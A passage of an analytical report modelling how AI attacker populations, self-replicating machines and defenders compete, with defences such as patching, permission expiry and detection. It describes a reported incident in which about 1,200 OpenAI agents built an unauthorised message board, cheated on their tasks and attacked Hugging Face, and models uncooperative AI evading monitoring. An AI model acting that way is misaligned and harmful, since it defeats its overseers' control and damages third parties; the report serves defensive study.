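In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%. Growth requires 20%, so the 16 agents would die out. With $\beta = 0.035$, each doubling of the population removes only 2.4% of the remaining failures, but the success rate reaches 20% after nearly five doublings. A population of more than about 463 agents would therefore grow, even though its agents are individually no more capable than the 16 in the test.

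Growth just above the threshold is slow. If $\kappa = 1$ and $\mu = 0.2$, a population of 16 shrinks by 10% per interval, one of 1,000 grows by 2%, and one of 10,000 grows by 8%. Defenders facing 1,000 agents could win by removing 540 of them quickly and letting the rest die out. But two groups of 300, which would each decline separately, would grow if they merged.

### How much depends on the assumptions

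The formula raises a ratio close to 1 to the power $1/\beta$, which is about 29 in the example, so small changes in the inputs have large effects. If the 16 agents succeed 12% of the time instead of 10%, the critical size falls from 463 to 244. A company running 300 agents could cross the threshold by upgrading its model, without adding any agents. If defenders remove 25% of agents per interval instead of 20%, the critical size rises to about 2,900.

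The example also assumes that a thousand agents do a thousand times as much useful work as one. Crawley and Tanaka try three less favourable cases. If work grows as $A^{0.72}$, because agents duplicate effort, the critical size is about 1,714. If work levels off at around 1,500 agents, because they share a channel with limited capacity, the critical size is about 550, but a $\beta$ below about 0.026 would then rule out growth at any size. If agents in very large groups interfere with one another, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow.

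Three other assumptions concern gains and losses. Crawley and Tanaka discuss how these assumptions could fail, but the calculations below are this report's own. They use the same example, with $\kappa = 1$ and $\mu = 0.2$.

| Change to the example | Populations that grow |
|---|---|
| None | Above 463 |
| Losses rise by 1 percentage point per doubling | Above about 30,000 |
| Losses rise by 2.2 percentage points per doubling | None |
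| Room for 100,000 agents | About 480 to 36,000 |
| Room for 10,000 agents | None |
| Each success adds 50 agents, whatever the group's size | From 16 to about 30 |

Constant losses are plausible if agents drop out because stolen passwords expire or computing budgets run out. But a larger population is easier to detect, and one detected agent may lead investigators to others. Because collaboration helps so little in this example, losses that rise only slightly faster than successes would prevent growth.

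Large numbers can also help attackers escape. Suppose a population of agents would grow by 10% per interval without collaborating, and a response team can remove at most 50 agents in that time. A population of 400 then shrinks by 10 per interval, while one of 600 grows by 10. The critical size is 500, and it exists only because the defenders' capacity is limited. There was a similar threshold in the earlier aimed-fire example, where 1,000 defenders could stop at most 618 equally effective attackers.

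The second assumption, unlimited resources, matters less when capacity is large. Capacity here means the number of agents the reachable machines can run, which is far smaller than the number of machines if most of them lack a suitable GPU. In the table, gains are proportional to the unused capacity. With capacity for 100,000 agents, scarcity hardly changes the critical size, though it stops growth at about 36,000. With capacity for only 10,000, the group narrowly fails to become good enough to grow before resources run short.

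The most doubtful of the three assumptions is that gains are proportional to population. It fits an attack that lets every agent install copies, such as one exploiting a flaw shared by all of a cloud provider's machines, but not an attack that captures one company's 50 servers, which hold the same number of new agents whether 16 or 1,000 took part. In that case larger groups gain less per member, and the population settles at around 30 instead of continuing to grow.

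Crawley and Tanaka present their theory as a starting point for experiments and don't say whether any existing population is near a threshold. Their practical conclusion, that a test of a few agents can't rule out growth in a much larger group, still holds under most of these changes.

### Do more agents make better hackers?

The published evidence covers either small groups of agents or tasks other than cyberattacks. Crawley and Tanaka cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that agents completed more steps of a simulated cyberattack as they used more computing effort, and that each doubling of effort added a similar number of steps. Zhihao Zhan and colleagues found the same pattern when they increased the number of agents, up to 1,024, but their agents' task was reproducing software.

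The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from OpenAI, which reported results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of whether AI can write a working attack on a known software flaw. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to those results and got a $\beta$ between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning each agent did. This means each doubling of the number of agents removed 1.7% to 4.7% of the failures.

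With that range, the critical size in the earlier example goes from about 1,800 down to 88. The real uncertainty is wider, because each fit uses only three points, OpenAI published no error margins, and many other curves would pass through the same points. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, $\beta$ was between 0.113 and 0.328, so the benefit of working together depends a lot on the task.

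More agents don't always help. Crawley and Tanaka also cite 2026 work by Yubin Kim and colleagues in which coordination overhead could reduce or cancel the benefits. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, 16 agents together wrote only about 4.5 times as much text as one agent, so we can't assume they did 16 times as much work.

The largest published cybersecurity test in this series used 16 agents, but OpenAI has run about 10,000 at once on a math problem. That is more than nine doublings, and nobody outside the companies knows how hacking ability changes over that range.

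### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity tasks in separate test environments. The agents found a way to communicate through an internal system and set up an unauthorised message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

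Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat on their tasks. More than 50 were posting within a few hours of the first message. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of one agent finding a way to obtain data from the company, hundreds were using the same method and trying to get further in. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages.

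The agents did much of what Crawley and Tanaka's model assumes. They shared discoveries, divided the work, and built on one another's results. One agent handed its project to another that had the same task and a larger budget. Some ended their own runs early to gather information for the others.

The incident is weaker evidence about population growth. Crawley and Tanaka count an agent that joins the effort as a new member, so the group did grow quickly by recruitment. But all the recruits were agents that OpenAI was already running, so the group could not grow beyond their number. Sourbut (2026) uses the incident in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* to distinguish breaking into systems and breaking out of containment, which have both happened, from a full escape, which remains hypothetical.

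It also doesn't give a value for $\beta$. There was no comparison group of agents working alone, so nobody can tell how many would have found the same route without the message board.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

An attacker doesn't have to improve itself if AI companies keep improving the models it can use. How fast $x$ falls may therefore depend on whether AI is speeding up AI research.

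The best evidence comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that, on tasks with clear specifications, Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration.

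The estimate depends on how one measures progress. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from other developers, it got 1.4. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

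*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can check only part of the argument. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

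An earlier METR note used the amount of code Anthropic produces to estimate how much AI raises researchers' output. If coding took up half of researchers' time before AI, and they now write eight times as much code of the same quality, a standard economic formula gives a total output of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8 times the old level. METR (2026) found that output more than doubled under every model it tried, but AI-written code may be wordier or less useful than the earlier human-written code.

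By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. A month later, DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's new head credited Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The two companies may really differ, or they may be measuring different things. AI can speed up many tasks without speeding up the whole process if the remaining tasks take as long as before.

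Faster research doesn't necessarily favour attackers. If both sides benefit equally, whichever side was gaining ground gains it faster. If open-weight models stay six months behind while progress doubles in speed, that gap contains twice as much progress, which helps defenders who use the best models. But defenders also have to test their improvements and install them across a whole organisation, and that work may not speed up as much as AI research does.

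### When the defender produces the attacker

In August 2026, the research group EleutherAI published a model of a slower conflict inside AI development. AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Some of that work is cooperative, meaning it supports human oversight and tends to produce successors that do the same. The rest is uncooperative, meaning it undermines oversight and tends to produce more of the same.

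Uncooperative work has two sources in the model. Cooperative systems and people produce some by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, and existing uncooperative work reproduces itself. Monitoring catches part of the total, and developers fix part of what it catches. Once AI does nearly all the work, the uncooperative share $w$ settles where

$$w = \frac{(1 - \phi)\,[\ell(1 - w) + kw]}{F}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the leakage rate, $k$ is how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work, $\phi$ is the fraction of uncooperative work intercepted by fixes, and $F$ is total new output.

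EleutherAI's central estimates are $\ell = 0.062$ and $k = 1$. The uncooperative share rises from 5% to about 25%. At that point, leakage amounts to about 5% of potential output and self-reproduction to 25%. Fixes intercept roughly a fifth of this combined 30%, which leaves 24%. Because fixes also destroy some output, that 24% is 25% of what remains.

This attacker has no critical population size under the central estimates. The uncooperative share ends up at the same level wherever it starts, and the defender can't reduce it to zero because the defender's own work keeps adding to it. In the contact-fighting model, by contrast, a defender who destroys the last attacker wins permanently.

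The defender also captures work from the attacker. When monitors catch a fault and developers retrain the system, it works cooperatively again. EleutherAI assumes that 30% of intercepted work returns this way and that filters and other measures destroy the remaining 70%.

The number of uncooperative systems matters mainly because they develop ways to avoid detection. EleutherAI assumes that, relative to its size, the uncooperative side is twice as productive at evasion as the cooperative side is at monitoring. The uncooperative side therefore becomes harder to observe as its share grows, unlike in the case where a larger population is easier to detect.

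The speed of AI development doesn't affect the final share, because the model measures progress by the growth of AI labour rather than by calendar time. Speed applies equally to both sides and cancels out, just as equal speed-ups left the sign of the trend in $x$ unchanged. A faster takeoff only gives people less time to notice a problem and react.

EleutherAI treats a share above 10% as high-risk. When it drew the uncertain values at random, 35% of the simulated futures stayed below 10%. The central case would also fall below 10% with about three times as much monitoring, or if known problems were fixed six times as fast. If opportunities for uncooperative systems to spread come and go, the fraction of futures that stay below 10% drops to between 20% and 29%, because a brief advantage for these systems can do lasting damage that a brief disadvantage does little to offset.

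These results rest on weak measurements. EleutherAI has no strong reason for assuming the twofold advantage in evasion, and it assumes all current misbehaviour can reproduce itself, which it acknowledges isn't true today. If only a tenth can, the final share is around 1.5% instead of 25%. The model also doesn't let uncooperative systems attack or capture cooperative ones, so it probably understates the danger once uncooperative systems have a large share.

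### Could captured computers pay for self-improvement?

An AI attacker could try to speed up its own progress with the machines it captures. Most such attackers would be unable to train a leading model from scratch. Suppose training takes $10^{27}$ operations, and one H100 GPU delivers $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. The two million hijacked television boxes in the earlier estimate have the combined computing power of about 40 H100s, so they would need roughly 2,000 years. An attacker with 100,000 H100s would need about 290 days.

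That many GPUs is less than 1% of those shipped for data centres in recent years, but the attacker would have to hold them for months without anyone noticing. It would also need most of them in a few places, because training requires the processors to exchange large amounts of data very quickly. Scattered machines on ordinary internet connections would take much longer than calculated.

Smaller improvements take far less compute. Further training of a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, by the common rule of six operations per parameter per token. One H100 could do that in about half a day, given enough memory. The attacker could train on records of its own successful break-ins, and break-ins are easy to score because they either work or don't.

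Some improvements need no training. Notes from earlier generations sharply raised the success rate in Anthropic's installation tests, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident spread a new method to hundreds of other agents by posting it. Both took little more than the computing power needed to read a message.

Computing power spent on research can't be used for attacks. If an attacker moves 20% of its GPUs to research, its doubling time rises by 25%. If its population had been doubling every three days, after a month it would be a quarter of the size it would have reached without the research. The research helps the attacker grow only if it raises the success rate of attacks by more than a quarter, and does so soon enough to make up for the lost growth.

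The attacker can also wait for someone else to do the research. Given the lag that Mantell and Stewart report, in roughly half a year it could download an open-weight model about as good at hacking as today's best. If it can survive that long, captured computers are probably more useful to it for running the next open-weight model than for developing one.

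## Could self-building machines consume a physical industrial base?

No machine built so far could consume a physical industrial base. Robots have assembled copies of themselves in laboratories, but only from ready-made parts. If AI and robots could do all the work in an economy, its output would double about once a year, according to the most detailed estimates. By comparison, infections by the Code Red computer worm doubled in 37 minutes. Seizing factories would give an attacker that used such robots a head start but not a permanently higher growth rate. Microscopic machines could in theory multiply much faster, and how much warning defenders would get depends on how much heat the machines produce.

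### Closure

A computer worm can copy itself in seconds because someone else has already built the computer it runs on. A factory that copies itself has to make the building, machine tools, motors and control chips. Closure is the share of its own parts that a production system can make. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, add that the system must also make enough of each part, work fast enough, and supply its own energy and control.

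All the factories in the United States can together build more factories, so full closure is possible for a whole industrial economy with people running it, but it is much harder for anything small. Studies cited by Freitas and Merkle estimate that space manufacturing could reach 90–96% closure. Engineers call the parts a system can't make for itself "vitamin parts", after the vitamin C that people need but can't make. Chips are the leading example because making a few ounces of them takes many tonnes of equipment.

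A self-building system can start growing sooner if it doesn't have to make every part itself, but its need for the parts it can't make grows as fast as it does. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) modeled a robotic industry on the Moon and found that within a few decades, even tiny chips would become too expensive to launch in the quantities needed, so the industry would have to make its own.

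### What machines have done so far

Version 1 of RepRap, a 3D printer designed to copy itself, could print half of its plastic parts but none of its metal parts or electronics, according to *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016). Freitas and Merkle report that by 2004 researchers had built self-copying robots from toy bricks and run them without human control.

In *Robotic Budding* (October 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues demonstrated two robots, one with three modules and one with five, that each assembled another of the same design. A human operator steered each original robot so that spare modules attached to it magnetically and then separated as a complete copy. The modules already contained their motors, so the robots did the final assembly but made none of the parts.

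The demonstration closest to capture is in *Robot metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2025). Its robots are made of magnetic bars that can lengthen and shorten, and they can absorb parts from their surroundings or from other robots (Columbia Engineering, *Robots grow consuming other robots*). A robot that takes a bar from another grows by what the other loses. This works only because both use the same bars, and neither robot can make new ones.

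*Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) describes a design for a more complete system, in which 19 small machines would sort blocks, recycle them and build copies of the whole set. The design is meant to show that the problem is tractable, but the paper does not present a working machine.

### What sets the doubling time

If 1,000 tonnes of automated factories produced their own weight in new machinery each year, using 50 megajoules per kilogram, they would need an average of 1.6 megawatts. Halving that power would halve their output.

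New machinery also takes time to install and start up. Let $y$ be yearly output per tonne of working machinery and $L$ the build time in years. The machinery that starts work today was made by the smaller stock that existed $L$ years ago, so the growth rate $g$ satisfies

$$g = y\,e^{-gL}, \qquad \text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{g}.$$

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026) uses a model of this kind to show why build time matters more as growth gets faster.

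| Output per tonne per year ($y$) | Build time ($L$) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne | None | 8.3 months |
| 1 tonne | 6 months | 11.8 months |
| 1 tonne | 12 months | 14.7 months |
| 0.5 tonnes (half the power) | 6 months | 20.4 months |
| 2 tonnes | 6 months | 7.3 months |

Closure doesn't appear in the table because it has no effect until the missing parts run short. Suppose the factories have a closure of 96% and can buy at most 400 tonnes a year of the missing 4%. They can then produce at most 10,000 tonnes of machinery a year. With a six-month build time, they reach that limit after 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years, and from then on they grow by a fixed amount each year. Halving the missing share to 2% allows one more doubling, which takes about a year.

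An attacker could also steal the parts it can't make. At 96% closure, each tonne of stolen chips and other missing parts is enough for 25 tonnes of new machinery, so a warehouse full of these parts could be more useful to the attacker than a factory.

### How fast could factories double?

The most detailed estimates come from Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) starts from US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He assumes that AI and robots replace every worker and that technology otherwise stays the same, then calculates the fastest rate at which these industries could expand together.

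If all output goes into expansion, the economy doubles in 1.2 years if plants run as they would in a national emergency, and in nine months if they never stop. These figures allow for poorer ores and for delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. In an example where people consume part of the output, the doubling times rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years.

Part 3 lets production methods change. An economy without human workers needs no offices, and if robot labour is cheap, it can return to older methods that use more labour and less machinery. It can also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. These adjustments lower Binder's central estimate to between four and eight months, though several are uncertain.

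A single robot could pay for itself much sooner. A $30,000 robot that works day and night, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, would do so in six weeks. But doubling the number of robots also requires more mines, power stations and machine-tool plants, which take longer to pay for themselves.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought estimate that a robot could return 200% of its cost a year, so the robot population could double within months. They also point out that duckweed doubles its mass in under two days. This shows that physical things can copy themselves much faster than factories do, but it is weak evidence of how soon anyone could build a useful machine that copies itself that fast. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss a case for doubling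 times of a week.

The change from today's economy would be slower. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects total production to take several years to double at first, because autonomous robots and the machine tools needed to build them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

In a model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, the tasks that machines can't do hold back total output, however productive the machines become. Binder replies that if people still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could support a twentyfold expansion. That works only if those workers can learn the remaining task and the machines do the rest reliably.

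Another dispute is whether chip production can expand fast enough. One reader, commenting on Part 1, argues that it may not, even with massively increased spending. Binder thinks chips are too small a share of the machinery for production to fall short, but acknowledges not having studied the question in detail. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on a forum comments that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

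These estimates also describe a whole economy, with hundreds of industries supplying one another. An attacker holding a few dozen factories would have far lower closure. Unless it could trade, it would have to steal what it couldn't make, so its growth would depend on the defender's stocks. Even if it doubled every year, the 12.3 doublings in the earlier example of a late response would take more than twelve years. A defender with the same technology could expand its own industry just as fast during that time.

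### What is a captured factory worth?

An adversary that captures a factory saves the time and materials needed to build one. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. The wait for some specialised equipment is over a year (see Part 1), and chip plants also need a long period of adjustment after construction.

Suppose the attacker has productive machinery $M$ and captures a further amount $S$ that it can use straight away. This puts it ahead by

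$$\log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{M}\right)$$

doublings. An attacker with 10 factories that captures 30 similar ones gains two doublings, which is two years if it doubles annually. An attacker with 1,000 factories gains only about two weeks from the same 30. Captured factories therefore matter most to an attacker that is still small. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* reaches a similar result for outside investment in an automated economy, which brings growth forward without changing its long-run rate. To keep growing faster than its own factories allow, an attacker has to go on capturing more, until there are none left to take.

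The share of a captured plant that counts towards $S$ depends first on its tooling. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, most output is machinery, metal and other heavy goods. A machine-tool factory would help an attacker build more factories, while a clothing factory would be useful mainly for its motors and electronics.

Even a suitable plant runs only as long as its stocks last, so if it has two weeks of parts and the defender still controls its suppliers, the attacker gets two weeks of production. The plant also needs power. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that produces 100,000 tonnes a year needs about 170 megawatts continuously. An attacker that captures the smelter but not its power supply can use the metal already there but can't make more.

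A captured factory also needs a workforce. Past conquerors of industrial countries could usually keep most of the existing workers at their posts. An AI attacker without capable robots would need people too, while one with such robots would still have to learn how each plant works. Binder notes that existing production processes are designed for workers with human hands, so the robots might have to rebuild parts of the plant before they could run it. For these reasons, the capture fraction $c$ for a factory could be close to zero at first and rise over months.

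### Machines that eat living things

In theory, the fastest self-building machines would be microscopic. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) examines the "gray goo" scenario, in which tiny robots take carbon and energy from living things to make more robots. The defended base is all life on Earth, about $5 \times 10^{15}$ kilograms of it. Since 23% of that is carbon, Freitas estimates it could become about $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ kilograms of carbon-based machines.

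Freitas's smallest replicator has about 70 million atoms. Its mechanical arms place around a million atoms a second, so a copy takes roughly 100 seconds. The descendants of one machine would consume all life in about two hours if assembly speed were the only limit.

Material shortages and travel time would slow self-building machines. Freitas found that existing designs contain much more sulphur than living matter does, and waiting for enough of it could make each copy take up to 41 times as long. A better design could reduce this closure problem. Machines carried by the wind from a single place would need about a month to cover the Earth, but an attacker who released them at a million sites could cut this to 40 minutes.

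Waste heat is harder to avoid. The warmer the Earth's surface, the more heat it radiates into space. Freitas calculates that at an average temperature of $T$ kelvin, the surface can get rid of all the heat from sunlight and still radiate an extra

$$(2.8 \times 10^{7})\,T^4 - 1.75 \times 10^{17} \text{ watts}.$$

At 285 K, about 4°C above the model's starting temperature, this is roughly $10^{16}$ watts. Freitas assumes that the machines release 100 megajoules per kilogram and estimates the heat from their last doubling at $5 \times 10^{23}$ joules. Dividing the heat by the power gives about 20 months for that doubling, and faster growth would make the Earth hotter.

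| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 10 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 20 months | 2 months |
| 300 K (27°C) | 4 months | 12 days |
| 373 K (100°C) | 12 days | 1 day |

The heat limit applies only late in the process. With a temperature limit of 300 K, the machines can multiply at full speed until they weigh 50 million tonnes in total. That takes less than two hours if they start well spread out and find all the elements they need. The remaining 17 doublings take about seven months. Freitas proposes watching for hot spots with infrared satellites, which might reveal the machines much earlier than a change in the world's average temperature would.

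The seven-month estimate is probably too long. Freitas calculates the heat from the last doubling by counting 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter. But Freitas also estimates that only 23% of that matter can become machines, and half of those machines already exist when the last doubling begins. Counting only the machines built during that doubling reduces the estimate to about four weeks.

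Soon after the paper appeared, Finney (2000) raised a different objection in *Freitas on Gray Goo*: an attacker that wanted to avoid detection would use machines that waste less energy. Plants already manage 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. Finney pointed out that at 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. With both corrections, it would be less than three days.

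### The defence Freitas calls for

Freitas would have defenders build machines in advance that can destroy replicators but can't copy themselves. To stop the attackers from growing, the defenders need a total mass of

$$M_D \ge \frac{t_d}{\tau}\,M_A,$$

where $M_A$ is the mass of the attackers, $\tau$ is the time an attacker takes to copy itself, and $t_d$ is the time a defender takes to find and destroy one. If $\tau$ is 100 seconds and $t_d$ is 10, one tonne of defenders can hold back ten tonnes of attackers. If finding each attacker takes an hour, it takes 36 tonnes of defenders to hold back one. Freitas expects $t_d$ to be much shorter than $\tau$, but that is least likely early in an outbreak, when attackers are rare and hard to find.

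The condition also assumes that defenders are never lost or captured. Attackers that can digest living things might also be able to digest defensive machines made of similar materials, and a larger defensive fleet would then give them more raw material.

Freitas worked out in detail one defence against solar-powered machines that multiply in the air. The machines would go from blocking 1% of sunlight to blocking all of it in about three and a half hours. A million sites would each launch 88 kilograms of defenders carrying fine nets, which could sweep the whole atmosphere in a day. That is too slow to keep the machines from blocking the sunlight, but they stop multiplying exponentially once they shade one another, so the defenders could still catch up.

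Watching for attackers inside living things would take more resources. Checking every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year would require $10^{21}$ microscopic monitors, which together would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts of power.

Finney's strongest criticism is that this compares defenders and attackers from different stages of technology. The defenders can inspect every cell on the planet, while the attackers use energy less efficiently than a plant. Someone could probably build a crude replicator long before anyone could build such a monitoring system. Freitas expected even the replicator to require a long, deliberate effort, which would give defenders time to prepare if they knew about it. Freitas and Merkle later wrote that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

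## Which defences change the outcome?

Defenders can change who wins by raising $x$, the number of attackers they destroy per unit lost, far enough above $c$, the number of new attackers each loss creates. They can do that by catching more intruders or by making captured units useless. Slowing the attack helps them win only if they use the extra time for something else. Shutting down networks is the most extreme way to slow it, and does enormous harm. Defenders could also release self-copying programs, but the best-known attempt on the public internet did a good deal of damage.

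### One fight with different defences

Suppose 100 attackers face 1,000 defended units in contact fighting. Every lost unit changes sides ($c = 1$), and defenders destroy nine attackers for every ten units they lose ($x = 0.9$). With $a = 0.001$ per day, each attacker initially takes one unit a day. The defenders lose half their units in five and a half days and 90% in about 15. Eventually they lose them all, and 200 attackers remain.

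Halving $a$ while $x$ stays at 0.9 lengthens those 15 days to 29 but doesn't change the result. Cutting $c$ to 0.5 leaves the defenders with 750 units, and no attackers remain. Any $c$ below 0.8 would have been enough for the defenders to win.

| Change to the example | Defended units left | Attackers left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 |
| Halve $a$, same $x$ | 0, in twice the time | 200 |
| Make half of all attacks fail, same removals per attack ($x = 1.8$) | 875 | 0 |
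| Cut $c$ to 0.5 | 750 | 0 |
| Split the base into ten sealed parts, with all attackers in one | 900 | 110, trapped |
| Raise $x$ to 1.4 | 750 | 0 |
| Rebuild at $r = 0.05$ per day | 0 | 218 |

The defences in the second and third rows both halve the rate at which attackers take units, but they affect detection differently. A limit on how many connections a computer can open slows the attackers, but defenders also meet them half as often. If defenders instead patch half the machines, the attackers waste half their attempts. As long as each attempt is as likely as before to give the attacker away, defenders remove twice as many attackers per machine lost. Patching can therefore win if defenders can also detect attackers, but without detection it only delays the attack on the machines that remain vulnerable.

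### Patching and hardening

The best evidence for hardening is that big worms became rare. Halstead and Righetti count many large outbreaks between 1998 and 2005, often the work of individual hackers, and very few since. They attribute much of the decline to email filters and automatic updates. When Microsoft turned on updates by default in Windows XP in 2004, the share of up-to-date users rose from 5% to 90%. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users compromised by WannaCry. Windows 10 was the company's newest system at the time.

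Patches still take time to reach machines. In data from 2008 to 2014, it took around 100 days for half of users to install a patch. Halstead and Righetti think 90% of users of popular software now install patches within two weeks to three months, though they lack good recent figures. Attackers can be much faster, because a patch shows them where the flaw was. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, wrote working attacks for 18 of 21 recently patched flaws in the core of Windows. It finished the first one 31 minutes after the patch came out.

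Defenders can't install a patch until maintainers have written it. Halstead and Righetti report that in tests before its release, Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. AI can also help write patches, but if it finds flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, the backlog of unpatched flaws will grow.

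Halstead and Righetti expect a release of more capable models to raise the risk of worms for between two weeks and three months. After that the effect is less clear. Developers can use the same models to remove flaws from software before they sell it. Halstead and Righetti think this could start to help after 6 to 12 months, as new versions replace old ones. It doesn't help cameras or routers whose makers have stopped issuing updates.

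### Making captured units useless

Denial lowers $c$. An army can do this by blowing up its guns before it retreats, and Soviet engineers did it by flooding the Donbas mines. Defenders of computers can do it without destroying anything, by revoking a stolen key or password.

The same idea can work for hardware. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes that autonomous robots should need regular cryptographic permission from a human-controlled system. The hardware or firmware would enforce this, so software on the robot couldn't override it. A captured robot would run until its permission expired and then stop. Owners of AI chips could in principle use the same scheme to stop a stolen GPU from running an intruder's model.

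In the example above, if attackers capture units at random moments in the renewal cycle, permissions would have to expire within about 11 days to keep captured units from multiplying at first. If each defended unit renews its permission once a day, a captured unit takes an average of about a third of another unit before it stops or a defender destroys it, compared with 1.1 without expiry. The base then loses about 170 units instead of all 1,000, even if the original 100 attackers need no permission.

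A permission system also creates risks. If the server that issues permissions goes down, the defender's units stop too, which could be worse than the attack if those units are ambulances or power stations. An intruder who captures the server can keep every stolen unit running and switch off the rest. It is also easy to revoke keys incompletely, as Trivy's defenders found.

Lowering $c$ is nonetheless the most neglected of these defences relative to its effect in the model. A defender who can't improve detection or accuracy can still win by making half of what the enemy captures useless.

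### Limiting what each intruder can reach

Segmentation divides a network into parts with guarded connections between them, which lowers the number of units each intruder can attack. In the example, ten sealed parts save 900 units if the attackers all start in one part, but none if ten attackers start in each part.

Carpenter, in *Cyber Power Through Propagation Control*, models a company's network as computers, accounts and services, linked wherever control of one gives access to another. Each compromised item spreads the intrusion at rate $\beta$. Defenders isolate it at rate $\gamma$ or repair it at rate $\rho$, so the reproduction number is

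$$R_0 = \frac{\beta}{\gamma + \rho}.$$

Segmentation lowers $\beta$, and so does giving each account only the access it needs. More staff and automatic responses raise $\gamma$. The time an intruder spends preparing before it spreads affects the pace but doesn't appear in the formula.

In the earlier example of a worm among 1,000 computers, technicians took two days to remove an infected machine and the reproduction number was 4. The defenders could bring it below 1 by limiting each machine to fewer than a quarter of the others, or by removing infected machines within 12 hours. They could also halve the reach and remove machines in a little under a day, which may be cheaper than relying on either measure alone.

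Carpenter presents a theory with no experiments, and the simple formula treats all connections alike. But in a real company, a single administrator's account can often open every part of the network, so an intruder who steals it can ignore the boundaries. Segmentation also gets in the way of ordinary work, and employees who need to cross a boundary every day will press for exceptions. Most computers don't help each other, so separating them doesn't weaken them the way splitting up an army weakens it under aimed fire.

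### Catching intruders sooner

Detection raises $x$ and lets the defence start earlier. Its main strength is that an intruder has to escape notice repeatedly. If defenders make 1,000 checks during an intrusion and each has a 1% chance of finding the intruder, it escapes them all about four times in 100,000. To have an even chance of escaping, it must cut the risk per check to about 0.07%.

*A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (Spey and Rogozinski, 2024), a study for the US Navy, reached a similar conclusion by simulating two sides that break into each other's networks. Simulated intrusions ended very quickly unless the intruders were several orders of magnitude better at hiding than defenders were at finding them. The lengths of real intrusions followed the same statistical distribution as the lengths of simulated ones.

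This is less reassuring for defenders than it sounds, because real intruders often stay hidden for days. Mandiant's median of ten days suggests that many have an advantage of this size. An AI worm that makes errors in more than half of its attempts, as the Toronto prototype did, probably doesn't have it yet.

Spey and Rogozinski also found that each additional detection tool helps less than the one before, so defenders gain more from improving the tools they have than from adding more of the same quality. Their other main result is that attacking the enemy's cyber tools wastes effort that would be better spent on a valuable target outside cyberspace. That result probably doesn't carry over to worms, because in their model a neutralised tool is gone, whereas a worm turns each machine it takes into a new attacker.

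Once an alarm goes off, the defender has to isolate the suspect machine. People are too slow to do this against a worm like Slammer, so isolation has to be automatic, and it will sometimes disconnect healthy machines. Among 100,000 computers, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand per day would disconnect 100 healthy machines daily. An intruder could also trigger alarms on purpose so that the defender shuts down its own network. Gruetzemacher compares automatic isolation to the circuit-breakers that halt stock trading or shut down a nuclear reactor. These circuit-breakers work because people accept an occasional needless halt and because restarting is quick.

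### Restoring what the attacker takes

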